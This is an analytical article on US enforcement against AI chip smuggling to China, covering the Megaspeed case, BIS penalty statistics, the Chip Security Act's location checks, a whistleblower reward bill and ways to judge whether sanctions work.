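Noticing it early did not lead to quick action. The investigation began at some point in 2024, and the criminal inquiry was publicly confirmed 22 to 34 months later, in November 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. It is unclear whether those chips came from Nvidia or through other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, which cites the Times. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

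The accounts also differ on why the case was transferred. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead after the inspection in June 2025. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Times report that the transfer happened only late that year, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted Commerce. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

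A shortage of agents doesn't explain the 17 months between the inspection and the Entity List notice, though it can explain a slow investigation. By the July 2026 hearing, BIS had added nobody to the list for eight months, according to Legis1, and critics in both parties saw this as a concession to Beijing during the trade truce. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on 23 November, after weeks of bad publicity. More money would help BIS investigate such companies, but it would not make political leaders willing to list them.

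### The claim that penalties rose 18-fold

Kessler told Congress that BIS's monetary penalties rose "more than 18-fold", from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The arithmetic is correct (the rounded figures give a ratio of 20), but the comparison covers only two calendar years, and 2024 was unusually low. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023, so that year's total was at least 93 percent of the 2025 total. The joint statement on Megaspeed, as Business Today describes it, wrongly described the increase as 18-fold "over the Biden administration". Penalties averaged at least $79 million a year over President Biden's four years, so the 2025 total was at most about four times that average.

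A few cases also account for most of the money:

- Cadence's $95 million civil penalty was 88 percent of all civil penalties in 2025.
- Cadence also received a criminal fine of $78.5 million.
- A helicopter company and its owner received $75.3 million in fines and forfeiture. Their crimes included aircraft fraud and employing unqualified mechanics, and had nothing to do with chips.

These two cases make up $249 million, or 77 percent of the total. The other cases come to about $75 million, nearly five times the 2024 total. If that $75 million includes the $45 million that Cadence forfeited, subtracting the forfeiture leaves about $30 million.

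The total may also count some money twice. JD Supra's *Episode 389 — Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement* puts Cadence's whole payment at $140 million, which is $33 million less than the civil penalty and criminal fine combined. Agencies that settle at the same time often credit one payment against another.

The pattern continued in fiscal year 2026, when BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months, according to Mondaq. The Applied Materials settlement accounted for about 98 percent of that total.

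Indictments are a better measure of BIS's activity because one large company can't distort the count. They rose 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. BIS is bringing more cases and winning some much larger settlements, but its enforcement has not become 18 times stronger.

### Where the fines go

BIS doesn't keep the fines it collects. A general federal law requires agencies to send that money to the Treasury unless Congress has said otherwise. BIS could not use a $250 million fine on TSMC to hire staff, even though the fine would equal two years of its enforcement budget. Forfeited property, by contrast, usually goes into separate funds that pay for law enforcement.

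Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would bring in between three and ten times their cost each year. BIS asked for $152 million for the new agents and officers abroad. To reach the low end of his range, they would have to bring in $456 million a year, which is more than all the penalties of 2025. That is possible in a year with a settlement like TSMC's or Applied Materials', but in 2024 BIS's entire enforcement staff brought in $16 million.

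The argument could also distort BIS's priorities. If Congress funds agents because of the fines they collect, BIS will be under pressure to treat honest mistakes by rich companies as serious violations. Stopping a shipment before it leaves does more for national security than most fines, but it doesn't by itself bring in a fine.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to equip exported AI chips with a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on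 Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and that they have passed one every year for half a century.

The most ambitious option is a location check. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look closer without stealing the key.

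In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, the opposite in technical discussions, though never in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that overseas companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This makes it hard for Nvidia to keep objecting to the requirements on technical grounds.

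However, the bill doesn't require location checks. The House committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a data centre can move equipment before the inspector arrives. The Super Micro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers and swapped labels before inspections. Audits would also need many more inspectors, whereas software can check thousands of chips in a day.

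Another provision may matter as much. It would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list without telling the public, so other sellers had no warning. A report to BIS would at least let the government warn them.

Location checks would help only against diversion through resale. They would not catch another case like Sophgo's, because Huawei would be unlikely to build an American tracking system into its own processor. They also can't show who is remotely using a chip in Malaysia, or find chips sold before the requirement began. A smuggler could disconnect a chip, but if a thousand chips stopped responding at once, BIS would have good reason to visit the site.

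### Paying informants and allowing more time

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it awaits a House vote. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes its main terms. An informant whose original information leads to a successful case would get 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, and part of the fines would go into a fund for the programme. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days, and employers could not punish staff for lawful reports.

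The bill would give an insider at a foundry a strong incentive to come forward. If a TSMC employee's report had led to a $250 million fine, the reward would have been between $25 million and $75 million. The report might also have come in 2023, before most of the dies reached Huawei. The incentive is much weaker for an employee of Sophgo or Huawei, because BIS may never collect a fine from either. It is also weak for an informant in a smuggling ring whose members have no money left. The bill would therefore produce more tips about sellers than about buyers. Congress could correct this by letting BIS pay a fixed sum for information that stops a shipment. Spending bills already let BIS pay informants, but they don't guarantee informants a share of any fine.

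The protection against dismissal may not help employees in Taiwan. In 2014 a US appeals court refused to apply similar protections in a financial law to a Taiwanese compliance officer whom Siemens had employed in China. The size of the reward may therefore matter more to TSMC's staff than the protection.

Reviewing tips also takes time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants the same 10 to 30 percent, received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, although two people sent more than half of them. Even a tenth as many would be a lot for BIS, particularly with a 60-day deadline, so the programme will work well only if BIS gets the extra analysts in the budget request.

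Extending the limitation period from five years to ten would cost much less. The House bill to do so has not yet had a floor vote, and the Senate version has not passed. A ten-year limit would help BIS in cases like Sophgo's, where a diversion stays hidden for nearly two years and negotiations then take several more. But it would not give BIS more agents, and it would make delay easier to excuse. A company that pays a fine nine years after a sale may have replaced all the managers responsible.

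Both proposals have little time left, because any bill that hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. The Chip Security Act has a better chance because it is part of the defence package.

### How to tell whether a sanction worked

TSMC stopped making the Sophgo die in October 2024, before anyone had fined it, so any fall in Huawei's output since then is evidence about the effect of cutting off supply, not a penalty. John Moolenaar conflated the two in a December 2025 letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2025), when he praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" although the department had announced no penalty. He also doubted that China could make the Ascend 910C at scale "or even at all" without TSMC.

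Published estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, without explaining how he reached that figure. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 shipments for the same year. The two figures may not conflict, because SemiAnalysis counted processors made with the stockpiled TSMC dies and Kessler may have meant only new production in China. In September 2025 Bloomberg cited people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At the 75 percent survival rate that industry sources gave CSIS, Huawei would need 1.6 million working dies to make that many.

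The stock of TSMC dies was expected to last into 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be more informative. If it falls sharply, the loss of TSMC probably hurt Huawei, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could have the same effect. If it keeps growing, either SMIC has learned to make enough dies or Huawei has found another foreign supplier. Analysts could distinguish between these explanations by tearing down processors, especially if they bought them from many batches.

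Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on press reports, sellers' claims and other incomplete evidence.

Court cases provide a rough minimum for the number of smuggled chips. The hardware that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro, Earthmade and Gatekeeper cases was worth about $860 million in total. The order described in the Earthmade indictment works out at about $35,000 a chip, assuming eight chips per server. At that price, the three cases add up to about 25,000 chips over more than one year. If the think tank's median is roughly right, most smuggled chips have never been part of a prosecution. The office of Senator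 Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

The number of cases doesn't show whether smuggling is rising or falling. Suppose smugglers make 100 shipments in a year and BIS detects 20 of them. If it detects only 10 the next year, smugglers may have made half as many shipments, or they may have made 100 again and hidden them better. The extra indictments in 2025 could likewise reflect more smuggling, more agents or a few good informants.

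Prices would help to separate these explanations. If enforcement makes smuggling harder, the price of a smuggled server in China should rise relative to the price of the same server elsewhere. Analysts would have to allow for lawful imports, because a large delivery of licensed H200s would lower the black-market price.

Random inspections would be better still. BIS usually checks buyers it already suspects, so its results can't show how common diversion is overall, and its annual report gives the number of checks but not how many found goods missing. If BIS chose 200 overseas data centres at random each year and found chips missing at 10 of them, it could estimate that about 5 percent of all overseas data centres had missing chips, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A fall to 1 percent after a large penalty would be evidence of improvement, provided inspectors arrived without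 warning and tested the chips instead of reading the labels. The inspections would take up about a ninth of the checks that BIS already does each year.
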